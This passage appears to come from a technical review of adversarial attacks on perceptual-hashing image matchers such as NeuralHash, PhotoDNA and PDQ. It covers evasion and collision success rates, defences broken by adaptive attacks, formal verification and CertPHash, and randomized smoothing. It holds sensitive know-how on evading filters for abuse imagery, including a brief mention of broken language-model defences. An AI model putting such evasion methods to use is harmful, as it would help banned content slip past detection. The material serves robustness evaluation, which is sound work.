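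The difficulty of an attack depends heavily on the attacker's goal, and evasion is usually easier than crafting a collision. The equivalents in face verification are obfuscation, where attackers avoid being recognised as themselves, and impersonation. Two unrelated NeuralHash codes differ in about 48 of their 96 bits. If the matcher allows up to nine differing bits, an attacker can evade it by changing any ten bits. To create a collision, the attacker has to correct at least 39 of the 48 differing bits without changing the others.

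Finally, the tester has to define a successful attack, which requires a match threshold and a check on the unaltered inputs. Sun and colleagues count an evasion only if the matcher recognised the copy before the attack. Otherwise, the matcher's ordinary misses would count as successful attacks.

### The 2021 attack on NeuralHash

Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues presented *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021) as the first comprehensive study of deep perceptual hashing under attack. A few people had already published programs that produced NeuralHash collisions, but these showed only that collisions were possible. The researchers wanted to know how often an attacker would succeed.

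They had full access to the network. They hashed 20,580 photographs of dogs as a stand-in for the database of abuse images. They then took 10,000 unrelated photographs from ImageNet and tried to give each one exactly the same hash as one of the dog photographs, in at most 10,000 rounds of adjustment. They succeeded with 90.81 per cent, after an average of about 1,200 rounds. The altered pictures scored an average of 0.96 against their originals on the structural similarity index, where 1 means identical. Most had patches of colour, which were sometimes conspicuous but often hard to notice.

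The researchers aimed each photograph at the closest of the 20,580 hashes. If each bit of a hash were an independent coin toss, the closest would typically differ in about 29 bits, compared with 48 for a hash chosen at random. This is a fair test of an attacker who can match any image in a large database, but it probably overstates the success of one who must match a particular picture. Apple also encrypted its database, so a real attacker would first have had to learn some of the hashes in it.

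These results are for a matcher that Apple never used for its announced purpose and has since modified. Later work found the same weakness to white-box attacks in many other neural matchers, but also raised doubts about how much an attacker can achieve without the weights.

### Newer embedding models and face verifiers

Fairoze and colleagues tested embedding models for their watermark on a standard collection of photographs with heavily edited copies, and gave the attacker full access to the weights. The attacker tried to push the embeddings of copies apart and to pull those of different pictures together.

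The measure was the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen pair of copies as more alike than a randomly chosen pair of different pictures. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. SSCD, a network built for detecting copies, scored 0.986 before the attack. When the attacker could change each colour value by up to four levels out of 255, SSCD scored 0.057, which means it nearly always rated the different pictures as more alike than the copies.

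DINOv2 was the most accurate model before the attack, at 0.990, and it also resisted the attack noticeably better than the others. Across all the models, Fairoze and colleagues found a weak tendency for the more accurate ones to resist better. This gave them hope that models which capture human vision more closely will become robust without special effort. But they concluded that, for now, an attacker could efficiently break every model they tested.

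Results from Sun and colleagues in August 2026 give little support to that hope against white-box attackers. Six of the eight matchers they tested, including DINOHash, which is built on DINOv2, failed on every picture at all three limits on the size of the change. The other two, which their designers had trained to allow certified bounds, failed on about 94 per cent of pictures. The smallest limit allowed an average change of about 11 levels per colour value, so DINOv2's advantage could still be real for smaller changes.

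Kilany and Mahfouz report that face verifiers have also become more accurate on Labeled Faces in the Wild, rising from 97 to more than 99.8 per cent, but that these networks remain easy to fool with small changes to a picture. The benchmark does not test for this weakness, because nobody altered its pictures to fool a network. An accuracy of 99.8 per cent means 12 errors on its 6,000 pairs, but it does not show how many of the other 5,988 an attacker could make a network get wrong.

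### The dispute over black-box attacks

*Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) argues that earlier studies treated perceptual hashes unfairly by giving attackers unrealistic freedom. It tested PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash on 100 ImageNet photographs. The attacker saw only the hashes, could send up to 5,000 queries per photograph, and had to keep the change below 0.1, roughly 10 per cent of the brightness range per colour value. The study concludes that all three matchers show "significant robustness".

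No crafted collision succeeded against any of them. The evasion results are less reassuring and depend heavily on how many bits of the hash the attacker had to change. The table gives the success rate of the best of six attacks.

| Share of bits the attacker had to change | PhotoDNA | PDQ | NeuralHash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 64% | 99% |
| 20% | 100% | 10% | 77% |
| 30% | 92% | 1% | 28% |
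| 40% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

The study bases its conclusion mainly on the 30 per cent row. Even there, PhotoDNA fails 92 per cent of the time, so there is no real disagreement about evasion of PhotoDNA. According to the study's summary, Jonathan Prokos and colleagues had reached 90 per cent in 2023 with 30,000 queries and about twice the distortion. The new attack, which was meant to put theirs in perspective, was therefore stronger.

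The disagreement about NeuralHash results from the choice of threshold. The study used 30 per cent because most pairs of different pictures differ by more than that, but this threshold would produce too many false matches in a large database. In McKeown and Buchanan's measurements, the share of differing bits between unrelated photographs had an average of one half and a standard deviation of 0.060, so 30 per cent is about 3.3 standard deviations below the average. If the distances followed a normal curve, about one unrelated pair in 2,300 would fall within the threshold, and an upload compared with a million hashes would falsely match more than 400 of them. An operator would have to use a much lower threshold, and at 10 per cent the same attacks succeeded 99 per cent of the time. Apple's design requires an exact match, so changing a single bit is enough to avoid one.

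PDQ's longer hash spreads unrelated pictures more evenly, so a threshold of 30 per cent is much less of a problem. Shubham Jain, Ana-Maria Creţu and Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye reported in 2022 that they could evade PDQ for 73 per cent of pictures. The 2024 study reached 1 per cent, with the same 30 per cent of bits and about the same distortion. The number of queries probably explains the difference, since the 2022 study allowed up to eight million, 1,600 times as many as the 2024 study. The attack methods also differed, so the queries may not account for the whole gap.

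The results on crafted collisions differ even more. Prokos and colleagues brought 83 per cent of pictures within 30 per cent of a chosen PhotoDNA hash and all of them within 30 per cent of a chosen PDQ hash. The 2024 study had no successes at its main threshold of 10 per cent or at 30 per cent, so its stricter main threshold does not explain the difference. But the earlier attacks used hundreds of thousands to millions of queries and distortions of 0.19 and 0.42. The 2024 study calls its own pictures extremely noisy at distortions of 0.17 to 0.19. Both results can be correct because they describe attackers with very different budgets.

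Whether 5,000 queries is a realistic limit depends on where the matcher runs. It may be more than an attacker could make against an online service that returns only "match" or "no match" and watches for repeated attempts. It is far too low for an attacker who has the program, and outsiders have run copies of both PhotoDNA and NeuralHash on their own machines. The 2024 study did so too, and it reports that slow software restricted how many images and queries it could process. Its limit therefore partly reflects the testers' computing constraints rather than any operator's defences.

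The limit on distortion is easier to justify when an attacker alters a harmless picture to trigger a false alarm, because the picture still has to look harmless to its owner. Someone who wants to get a banned picture past a filter may not mind some noise, so the limit is harder to justify in that case.

Sun and colleagues provide the best-controlled measurement of how much an attacker's access affects evasion, because they kept the pictures, the threshold and the distortion limits the same and changed only the attacker. The attacker with the weights evaded the matcher 98.6 per cent of the time, compared with 20.6 per cent for the attacker with 1,500 queries, averaged over the three distortion limits and all eight matchers. For NeuralHash the rates were 100 and 35.2 per cent.

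Among the matchers that failed completely against white-box attacks, the success rate of black-box attacks ranged from 2.3 per cent for ViT2Hash to 73.1 per cent for SSCD. A low black-box rate can show that a matcher is hard to attack from outside, at least with those methods and that many queries. It is not evidence that the matcher would handle every input correctly. If somebody extracts or leaks the network, the protection may disappear.

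### What a failed attack proves

A successful attack proves that the matcher can fail, but a failed attack may only mean that the attacker used a poor method. The 2024 study ran six attacks on PhotoDNA with the same 100 photographs and the same limits, and each attack had to change 30 per cent of the bits. Three existing methods succeeded on 1, 0 and 0 per cent of the photographs. Adding a second stage to each raised these rates to 92, 69 and 19 per cent, so a tester who had tried only the existing methods would have found PhotoDNA nearly unbreakable.

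When an attack fails on all of 100 randomly chosen photographs, the 3/n rule limits its success rate on similar photographs to about 3 per cent. This bound applies only to that attack with that budget. No similar rule covers untried attacks, because the tester has no random sample of possible attacks to calculate from. Fairoze and colleagues say of their own results that a fixed attack gives only an upper bound on robustness, and that an attack tailored to a particular model would probably do more damage.

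Even thorough testing can miss a function that somebody has hidden in the network, because the function may stay inactive on every input the tester tries.

### Defences that passed their designers' tests

Researchers have proposed many ways to defend neural networks against altered inputs, and they usually report that attacks on the defended network fail. Other researchers have then broken many of these defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed using knowledge of the specific defence.

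In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences for image classifiers that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Seven relied on what the researchers called obfuscated gradients. These defences made the white-box attacker's usual calculation useless, for instance by adding randomness or steps that the calculation could not pass through. Standard attacks then failed, even though inputs that would fool the network still existed. The researchers adapted their attacks and broke six of the seven defences completely and the other one partly.

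In 2020 Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues broke 13 more defences, even though the designers had attempted adaptive tests. In 2025 Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke 12 defences for language models. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of these, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. Neither group tested image matchers, but a matcher's designer faces the same difficulty in thinking like an opponent who has read the design.

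The record for matchers is shorter and looks similar so far. In *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images*, Singhi, Yadav and colleagues (2025) first tried to protect their matcher, DINOHash, with DISCO, a defence from 2022. They found DISCO extremely vulnerable to a standard attack, although its designers had claimed that a different attack was the strongest. They called DISCO's reported robustness heavily overstated, but gave no figures for this.

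They then used adversarial training, in which the network learns from altered pictures as well as ordinary ones. They wrote that this alone makes attacks extremely difficult, even for somebody with full access to the weights. But they tested DINOHash with a longer run of the same kind of attack they had used to train it. Kilany and Mahfouz warn in their survey of face verification that defences of this kind protect against specific attacks and leave the network open to others.

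A year later, Sun and colleagues evaded DINOHash on every picture with white-box attacks. This refutes the general claim but not the original measurements, because Singhi and colleagues had allowed changes of at most eight levels per colour value, and even the smallest limit in the later attacks was about 40 per cent larger. Sun and colleagues also propose a defence, DualShield, which greatly reduced the success of their attacks, but these results again come from the designers' own tests.

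The 2024 black-box study also proposed a defence that randomly flips some bits of each hash. With 10 per cent of the bits flipped, the success rate of the best attack on PhotoDNA fell from 92 to 27 per cent. The study reran its earlier attacks but reported none designed to allow for the flips. It attributes the matchers' natural resistance to small, irregular changes in the hash, which make it hard for a black-box attacker to estimate a useful direction. This closely resembles the effect that misled designers in 2018. The irregularity can explain why these attacks failed, but it gives no reason to think that a better attack would fail.

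Some of the broken defences may still slow attacks or force attackers to damage the picture more, so this record doesn't show that every defence is worthless. But a designer's report that all attacks failed is weak evidence until people who want to break the defence have seriously tried.

### Reading an attack report

A good report identifies the exact version of the matcher and gives the rules of the test, so that readers can tell which attackers it covers. It describes several attacks, including at least one designed for the matcher's defences, and gives the result for each. It also gives the number of pictures tested. A success rate of 28 per cent on 100 pictures has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points, so small differences between matchers may be due to chance.

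The report should give success rates at several thresholds and several limits on the change, because a single average can hide the differences between them. For example, the four NeuralHash rates in the table above average 51 per cent, but that figure does not describe any matcher that could actually be run.

An operator also needs to know how many altered copies would still match, and a count of flipped bits doesn't show this. Jiang, Sun and colleagues, in *RD-PHash*, changed how PDQ and a similar hand-designed hash compute their bits, and report that attacks flipped up to 71 per cent fewer bits as a result. This is a real improvement in the hash, but if the matching threshold is 30 bits, an attack that now flips 40 bits instead of 100 still succeeds every time.

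Evasion rates should be reported with false-match rates measured at the same threshold. One of the certified matchers that Sun and colleagues tested resisted every black-box attack, but it also declared a match for every pair of unrelated pictures, so its perfect score was worthless. Results for crafted collisions should similarly be compared with results for unaltered pictures. In the 2024 study, one attack brought 43 per cent of photographs within 40 per cent of a chosen NeuralHash code. The study rightly did not count these as successes, because many unrelated photographs are already that close.

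Testers can detect some weak attacks by logic alone. A white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can, so if the white-box attack does worse, the testers have not used their access properly. If the attacker can change the picture without limit, evasion should succeed almost every time, since the attacker could replace the picture with a completely different one. If the success rate levels off well below 100 per cent as the limit is raised, the attack is failing to find changes that would work.

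An attack's success rate should also rise, or at least not fall, as the permitted change grows, because every picture allowed under a small limit is also allowed under a larger one. In the tests by Singhi and colleagues, DINOHash scored 62.0 per cent when the attacker could change each colour value by up to four levels, and did slightly better, at 64.8 per cent, when the limit was eight. This small difference might be due to chance if the two tests used different pictures. If they used the same pictures, the attack with the larger limit missed alterations that the attack with the smaller limit had found, and a stronger attack would have lowered the second score to 62.0 per cent or less.

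## Trying to prove that the matcher cannot fail

An unsuccessful attack does not show that a better one would fail. Formal verification is an attempt to prove that no input in a stated region makes the network fail. If each colour value of a 64 by 64 photograph may move up to eight levels in either direction, the region contains as many as 17 to the power of 12,288 pictures, or about 10¹⁵¹²⁰. Nobody can test them all, so a proof has to be derived from the network's arithmetic.

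### Splitting a network into cases

A verifier is a program that takes a network, an input region and an output condition. For a matcher, the region might be every picture within a perturbation radius of one photograph, and the condition that the hash stays within the match threshold of the original hash. The verifier looks for a counterexample, which is an input in the region that breaks the condition. It finds one, proves that none exists, or stops without an answer.

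This would be easy if networks computed only weighted sums, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. The verifier could find its largest value by setting each input to whichever end of its range gives the larger total. But most image networks apply a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, between the sums. A ReLU passes a positive number through unchanged, in which case it is called on, and replaces a negative number with zero, in which case it is called off.

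Once the verifier assumes which units are on and which are off, the network is linear, and standard methods can check the condition. But each unit that could be either on or off can double the number of cases to check. Ten such units give up to 1,024 cases, and 300 give up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed that a verifier can often avoid most of these cases. Their program treats a ReLU's input and output as separate variables. It lets them temporarily break the ReLU's rule, repairs the violations one at a time, and splits a unit into two cases only when it has to. They tested it on 45 experimental networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, each with 300 ReLUs. Earlier verifiers had handled only networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

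They proved that some of these networks never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and on a collision course. They also tested whether small changes to an input could change the network's advice. For one input, the proof took six seconds when changes were limited to a radius of 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1. A larger radius lets more units switch on or off, so the verifier has more cases to consider. For another input, the verifier proved the advice stable at 0.025 and found a counterexample at 0.05.

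### What the hardness result implies

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. No known method is fast on every instance of an NP-complete problem, and a fast method for one such problem would give fast methods for all of them.

The proof turns a well-known logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle has a list of yes-or-no variables and a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and asks whether some choice of answers satisfies every clause. Write 1 for yes and 0 for no. For a clause with the three terms q₁, q₂ and q₃, a single ReLU is enough to compute

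y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃).

If all three terms are 0, y is 0, and if at least one is 1, y is 1. A "not" is written as 1 − q. The network adds up the results for all n clauses, and the verifier must determine whether the total can reach n. A few more units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

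This worst-case result doesn't show that any particular matcher is hard to verify. Programs routinely solve large logic puzzles from practical problems, and in the aircraft networks the verifier never had to split close to all 300 units. The result also applies only to methods that always reach a definite answer. A method that may answer "unknown" can be fast on every network, but it may give that answer very often.

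Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once. But when a verifier reports that no counterexample exists, users usually have to trust it, because there is no known way to always write a short proof that none exists.

### Bounding every unit with intervals

The simplest fast method is interval bound propagation, which runs a lower and an upper bound through each layer of the network instead of a single input. *CertPHash* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy example with one unit per layer, weights of 2, 3 and 4, and an input anywhere between −1 and 2.

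| Step | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Input | −1 | 2 |
| Multiply by 2 | −2 | 4 |
| ReLU | 0 | 4 |
| Multiply by 3 | 0 | 12 |
| ReLU | 0 | 12 |
| Multiply by 4 | 0 | 48 |

The output therefore always lies between 0 and 48. A negative weight would swap the two bounds. For a sum, the method adds the lower bounds and the upper bounds separately. The method takes only about twice as long as running the network normally. It also shows which ReLUs need no splitting, such as the second one here, whose input is never negative.

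In this example the bounds are exact, since an input of 2 gives 48. But they usually become too wide once a network has several units per layer. If two identical units each compute ReLU(x) for the same x between −1 and 2, and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0. Interval propagation keeps only each unit's range, 0 to 2, so its bounds have to cover the case where one unit is 0 and the other is 2. It therefore gives bounds of −2 and 2.

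Those bounds are correct but loose. If the condition required the answer to stay between −1 and 1, it would hold, but the verifier would fail to prove it. Each layer of a deep network adds more looseness, so the final bounds can be too wide to prove anything.

### Keeping track of the input

Linear bound propagation reduces the slack by bounding each unit with two linear functions of its input x instead of two numbers. For x between −1 and 2, the graph of ReLU(x) lies on or below the line ⅔(x + 1), which joins its two endpoints, and on or above the line αx, for any slope α that the verifier chooses between 0 and 1.

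To bound the difference between the two identical units, the verifier takes the upper line of one and the lower line of the other:

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) ≤ ⅔(x + 1) − αx.

With α = ⅔, the terms in x cancel, leaving an upper bound of ⅔. The same reasoning gives a lower bound of −⅔. The interval is a third as wide as before, which is narrow enough to prove the condition that failed earlier. With α = 0, the upper bound is 2 again, no better than the simple method, so verifiers search for good slopes. Any slope in the permitted range gives a valid bound, so a poor choice can waste time but can't produce a false proof.

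Splitting on the sign of x closes the remaining gap. If x is negative, both units give 0, and if x is positive, both give x, so their difference is 0 either way. Two units have four combinations of on and off, but the verifier needs to check only two because these units are always on or off together.

Leading verifiers combine these steps in a procedure called branch and bound. They compute linear bounds for the whole region, split a unit if the bounds are too loose, and compute tighter bounds for each half. They drop any half in which the bounds prove the condition, so they may examine only a tiny fraction of the possible cases.

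### How large a network verifiers can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results of an annual contest between verifiers. Each problem consists of a network, a condition and a time limit. The table shows how many parameters (mostly weights) some of the networks have and how many of their input values may change.

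| Networks | Parameters | Input values |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Up to about 150,000 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, finding 1,182 counterexamples and 1,982 proofs. Even if all 209 unsolved problems were among the 400 from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, it solved at least 191 problems on networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, each within 100 seconds. Its developers had proposed those 400 problems, after removing ones that a simpler version of their method could prove. Only 18 problems used VGG-16, and some of them changed a single pixel, so they don't show that verifiers can handle networks of that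 size in general.

NeuralHash has about 2 million parameters according to Yang and colleagues, so a limit of a few million would include it but not FaceNet, which has 140 million. But NeuralHash receives 388,800 colour values, about 41 times as many as the TinyImageNet network, and each extra value can make the bounds looser. We therefore can't conclude from its parameter count alone that anyone could verify it. Matchers built on large transformers are even less likely to be verifiable. The small vision transformers in the table have fewer than 80,000 parameters, and their problems allow each colour value to change by only one level. Some larger networks in the competition also contain transformers, but only four or five of their input values may change.

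Training affects how hard a network is to verify at least as much as size does. Konstantin Kaulen supplied the competition with image classifiers that he had trained to be easy to verify. One classified 83.5 per cent of its test pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that 66.0 per cent of all the test pictures kept their correct label under any change of up to two levels per colour value. It reached no answer within 1,000 seconds for another 6.6 per cent. A wider version classified 85.4 per cent correctly, but α,β-CROWN proved the result for only 60.3 per cent and left 14.3 per cent undecided.

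How hard a network is to verify also depends on how it expresses its function. A program called ReluSplitter makes a network harder to verify without changing its outputs, by replacing units that are always on or always off with units that can switch between the two. A matcher's designer can make verification easier by training the network to have few units that can switch.

Verifiers can also be wrong. Of the 13 programs in the contest, eight gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a required counterexample. The winner did so once, and a program called Agate did so 955 times. Agate's developer attributes this partly to a late bug in how the program wrote out counterexamples. Vibecheck, which came second, had no recorded errors, although its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. To expose false proofs, the contest includes some problems with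 hidden counterexamples and others that encode logic puzzles with known answers.

If a verifier produced a full proof, a separate program could check it. Katz and colleagues planned this in 2017, and research on it is growing, but Ladner and colleagues still describe requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal.

### What changes when the network is a matcher

Each test picture for a classifier has a correct label, such as "dog", so the condition to prove is that this label's score stays above every other score. For a perceptual hash, the conditions concern pairs of pictures, because any code will do for a photograph as long as its copies get similar codes and other photographs don't.

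For evasion, the original photograph is fixed, so the verifier computes its hash once and then bounds the hash of every altered version. Suppose a hash consists of three numbers, the distance between two hashes is the sum of the absolute differences, and the match threshold is 30. The original hash is (50, 20, 80), and the verifier proves that within the radius the three numbers stay between 45 and 58, 18 and 25, and 70 and 84. They can then change by at most 8, 5 and 10, so the distance is at most 23 and every altered version within the radius still matches.

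The same bounds can rule out a crafted collision with a particular target. If the target's hash is (90, 60, 30), the altered picture's numbers differ from the target's by at least 32, 35 and 40. The total distance is therefore at least 107, so no alteration within the radius can produce a match.

Under exact matching, a verifier for NeuralHash would have to bound the weighted sum behind each of the 96 bits and show that none of the sums crosses zero. If a sum is close to zero for the original photograph, its bit can flip, and even a better verifier could not prove that it won't. If the matcher allows hashes to differ in a few bits, the verifier can leave that many bits undecided.

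The proof is much harder when both pictures can vary. Katz and colleagues describe a version of this problem in which a verifier must show that any two close inputs, anywhere in the input space, give similar outputs. The verifier has to analyse two copies of the network side by side, which doubles the number of ReLUs, and the analysis can't be limited to a small region around one picture. Katz and colleagues proved such conditions only for small networks.

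Crafted collisions are also hard to rule out when nobody knows which harmless picture the attacker will start from. The verifier then has to work backwards from the target's hash to find its preimage, the set of all inputs whose hashes match it. It can usually calculate only a larger set that is certain to contain the preimage. Some pictures that look nothing alike must share a hash, so the verifier can at most show that the preimage contains no pictures of some specified kind.

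### How CertPHash trains for provability

Yang and colleagues describe CertPHash as the first perceptual hash with certified protection against both evasion and crafted collisions. They trained new networks instead of trying to verify an existing matcher. The networks learned to imitate the hashes of existing matchers, while training kept the bounds tight enough for a proof.

In the main experiment, the network trained on 60,000 everyday photographs from the COCO collection, resized to 64 by 64 pixels. There was no correct label to learn from, so the network learned to predict each photograph's PhotoDNA hash, a list of 144 numbers. During training, a program randomly rotated, cropped, recoloured or compressed many of the photographs, and the network still had to predict the hash of the original.

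Three terms make up the training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Write f(x) for the network's hash, y for the hash it should imitate, δ for an alteration within the radius, and Δ for the match threshold. The anti-evasion term is a guaranteed upper bound on

max ‖f(x + δ) − y‖₁,

where the subscript 1 means that the distance is the sum of the differences. Ordinary adversarial training uses the worst alteration that an attack happens to find. Here the term covers the worst alteration that exists, because it comes from bound propagation. Reducing it teaches the network accurate hashes and tight bounds at once.

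The anti-collision term compares pairs of different pictures in the same training batch. The verifier calculates L, a guaranteed lower bound on the distance between their hashes when both pictures are altered. The penalty is ReLU(Δ − L), which is zero when L is above the threshold Δ and grows as L falls below it. Without this term, the network made many more false matches.

The third term, which the researchers call the functionality term, penalises a network if its internal bounds become much looser than they were at the start, or if its layers depend too heavily on either active or inactive units. It applies only during warm-up, while the perturbation radius grows gradually from zero to its target. Leaving it out made the network considerably worse at recognising cropped and mirrored copies.

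### What the certificates established

The researchers compared certified training with ordinary and adversarial training on the same kind of network. The table shows the share of COCO test photographs for which the verifier proved that no alteration within the radius could cause evasion.

| Training method and radius | 1 level | 2 levels | 4 levels | 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.40% | 57.28% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
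| Adversarial, 8 levels | 99.96% | 97.44% | 40.66% | 0.01% |
| Certified, 1 level | 100% | 100% | 93.93% | 79.51% |
| Certified, 2 levels | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96.14% |
| Certified, 8 levels | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Certified training makes the proof much easier, as the last column shows (100 per cent against 0.01 per cent). For the other 99.99 per cent of photographs, the bounds on the adversarially trained network were too loose to decide whether an attacker could evade it. A similar network for handwritten digits had no pictures certified at eight levels, but an attack succeeded on only 19.6 per cent of them, with alterations that changed some pixels by about 28 levels.

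Certified training also helped against actual attacks. The attacker could take up to 100 steps and change each photograph within a limit set under the Euclidean norm. It evaded the ordinary COCO network on 89 per cent of photographs, the network with adversarial training on 69 per cent, and the network with certified training on 1 per cent. The successful changes reached about nine levels, just outside the certified radius.

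The collision result comes from a different experiment. The researchers trained a four-layer network to imitate PDQ's hashes on MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits. They calculated an outer bound on the preimage of each test picture's hash and checked whether these bounds overlapped. At a threshold of 90, the certified no-collision rate was 95.41 per cent, compared with 0 per cent for ordinary and adversarial training.

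The code and trained networks are public, and the artifact appendix explains how to rerun both kinds of certificate, so other researchers can check the rates without repeating the training.

### Where the guarantees stop

A certificate with a radius of eight levels covers only alterations of one photograph that stay within that radius. Cropping or mirroring usually falls far outside it because a norm ball doesn't measure visual likeness. The researchers tested such edits on samples but proved nothing about them.

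Proofs that cover only particular photographs are more useful against evasion than against collisions. An operator knows which photographs are in the database and could run the verifier on each of them before relying on the matcher. The operator doesn't know in advance which harmless images people will upload, so it can't certify them against collisions in the same way.

A certified no-evasion rate, like the results of evasion attacks, means little without the false-match rate at the same threshold, because a looser threshold makes certification easier. For the COCO photographs, the threshold was 1,800, which allows the 144 numbers to differ by an average of 12.5 each.

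Yang and colleagues show that the hash remains useful, but their best-known accuracy result is for a different network. They report an average area under the ROC curve of 0.98 across 16 kinds of edit, compared with 0.93 for PhotoDNA and 0.84 for NeuralHash. The 0.98 is for the network trained at a radius of one level, which has a certified no-evasion rate of 79.51 per cent at eight levels. The area under the curve also covers all thresholds, so it doesn't give the false-match rate at a threshold of 1,800. They found slightly more false matches after training at four or eight levels.

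The collision proof covers less than its rate suggests. The researchers say that their verifier could not handle larger networks in this experiment. Even for the small network, they kept the bounds tight by searching for preimages only among pictures within 96 levels of a test digit at every pixel. Fewer than one in 10⁹⁰ of all possible 784-pixel pictures lie that close to a given digit. The researchers describe the search range as almost half of the pixel space, but that is roughly true only of a single pixel's range.

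This restriction leaves out the most obvious attack. Suppose an attacker alters digit B by up to eight levels per pixel until it matches the hash of digit A. If B has an evasion certificate, the altered picture still matches B's own hash, so it belongs to both preimages. Proving that the full preimages don't overlap would therefore rule the attack out. But if the digits have different shapes, B nearly always has a white stroke somewhere A is black. The altered picture is then more than 96 levels from A at those pixels, so the search around A doesn't cover it.

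The score is also hard to interpret. When two digits differ by more than 192 levels at any pixel, the two search regions can't overlap, whatever the network computes. By the published description, the ordinary and adversarially trained networks should therefore have scored well too. They scored 0 per cent, which Yang and colleagues attribute to loose bounds, so the scoring rule probably includes something the description omits. A forward check, like the one with three-number hashes above, would be easier to interpret. It needs one set of bounds per picture and a simple comparison for each pair, though it covers only the pictures the tester has chosen.

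Outside the certified radius, the same researchers still crafted collisions for 18.7 per cent of COCO pictures and 21.4 per cent of digits, with changes of up to about 26 and 13 levels respectively. On COCO, certified training did little better than adversarial training, which allowed collisions for 21.7 per cent of pictures. In a test closer to the intended use, they altered photographs of celebrities to match the hashes of explicit images. The success rate was zero at eight levels, 0.04 per cent at 16 and 21.3 per cent at 32. These attacks also stopped after a limited search, so a better attacker might succeed more often.

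The Euclidean certificates cover much less. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, the largest certified radius was 0.2, while the evasion attacks used changes of about 3.7. Spread evenly over a 64 by 64 picture, a change of 0.2 is less than half a level per colour value.

The main network has about 3 million parameters, slightly more than NeuralHash, but takes only 12,288 colour values as input. The researchers also timed training for networks with up to 100 million parameters. This shows that the method can run at that size, but not that the resulting bounds are useful. None of these certificates applies to PhotoDNA, PDQ or NeuralHash, because a proof about a network that imitates a matcher doesn't transfer to the original.

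### Proofs over real numbers and programs that round

Most verification methods assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round the result of nearly every operation in a network. A correct proof about the mathematical network may therefore not hold for the program people run.

Rounding can flip a hash bit when the weighted sum that determines it is close to zero, even if a proof shows that the exact sum is positive. Because rounding differs between devices, the proof's conclusion may hold on one phone and fail on another.

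The verifier is a program too, so it also makes rounding errors. When it calculates a lower bound of 0.0000001, the true lower bound may be slightly negative. One remedy is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the interval always contains the exact answer. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, say it accounts for rounding correctly when it runs on an ordinary processor, but they don't say the same of its faster mode on graphics chips. Katz and colleagues suggested repeating the verifier's calculations in exact arithmetic, but left this for later work.

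In earlier years, the competition's organisers accepted a counterexample even if it broke the stated limits by a small tolerance. One verifier could therefore correctly prove that no counterexample existed inside the limits while another found one just outside, and the rules could accept both answers.

In 2026 the contest's organisers required every counterexample to lie exactly within the input limits, and ran it on a fixed version of one standard program. If the output missed the condition for a violation by no more than 0.0001, the verifier still received its points, but the organisers didn't use the result to mark another verifier's proof as wrong. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise. It makes decisions repeatable, but a counterexample very close to the limit may be valid on one machine and invalid on another.

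An operator can avoid most of this trouble by requiring a margin. If the match threshold is 1,800 and the verifier proves that the distance never exceeds 1,700, the proof still holds when rounding errors add up to less than 100. The operator still has to bound those errors for the software and devices in use. Exact matching on the signs of 96 sums has no such margin in the threshold, so each sum needs its own margin from zero.

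The deployed program also has to decode and shrink the user's larger uploaded file before the network runs, whereas CertPHash's certificates start from a picture that is already 64 by 64 pixels. If the program shrinks the picture by plain averaging, a change of at most eight levels in the original stays within eight levels, apart from rounding. Some sharper resizing methods subtract part of the neighbouring pixels' values and can turn the same change into a larger one that the certificate doesn't cover. To extend the guarantee to uploaded files, the verifier would have to include the resizing step in the network it analyses.

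## Bounding the error by adding random noise

When a network is too large for a verifier to bound, an operator can get a guarantee by changing how the matcher decides. In randomized smoothing, a program makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, runs the matcher on every copy, and returns the majority answer. If the majority is large enough, a short calculation gives a radius within which no change to the picture can change that answer. The calculation uses only the share of votes, so it works for a network of any size.

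### From a share of votes to a radius

For every colour value, the program draws a random number from a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation σ that the operator chooses. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy matches the reference picture. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if p is above one half, the majority answer remains "match" for every change with a Euclidean norm below

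R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

Suppose that colour values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, and 99 per cent of noisy copies match. Then R is about 1.16. Within this radius, an attacker could change one value from 0 to 1, or change 1,000 values by about nine of the 255 brightness levels each. But an attacker who spreads the change evenly over all 388,800 values of a 360 by 360 photograph could change each by less than half a level.

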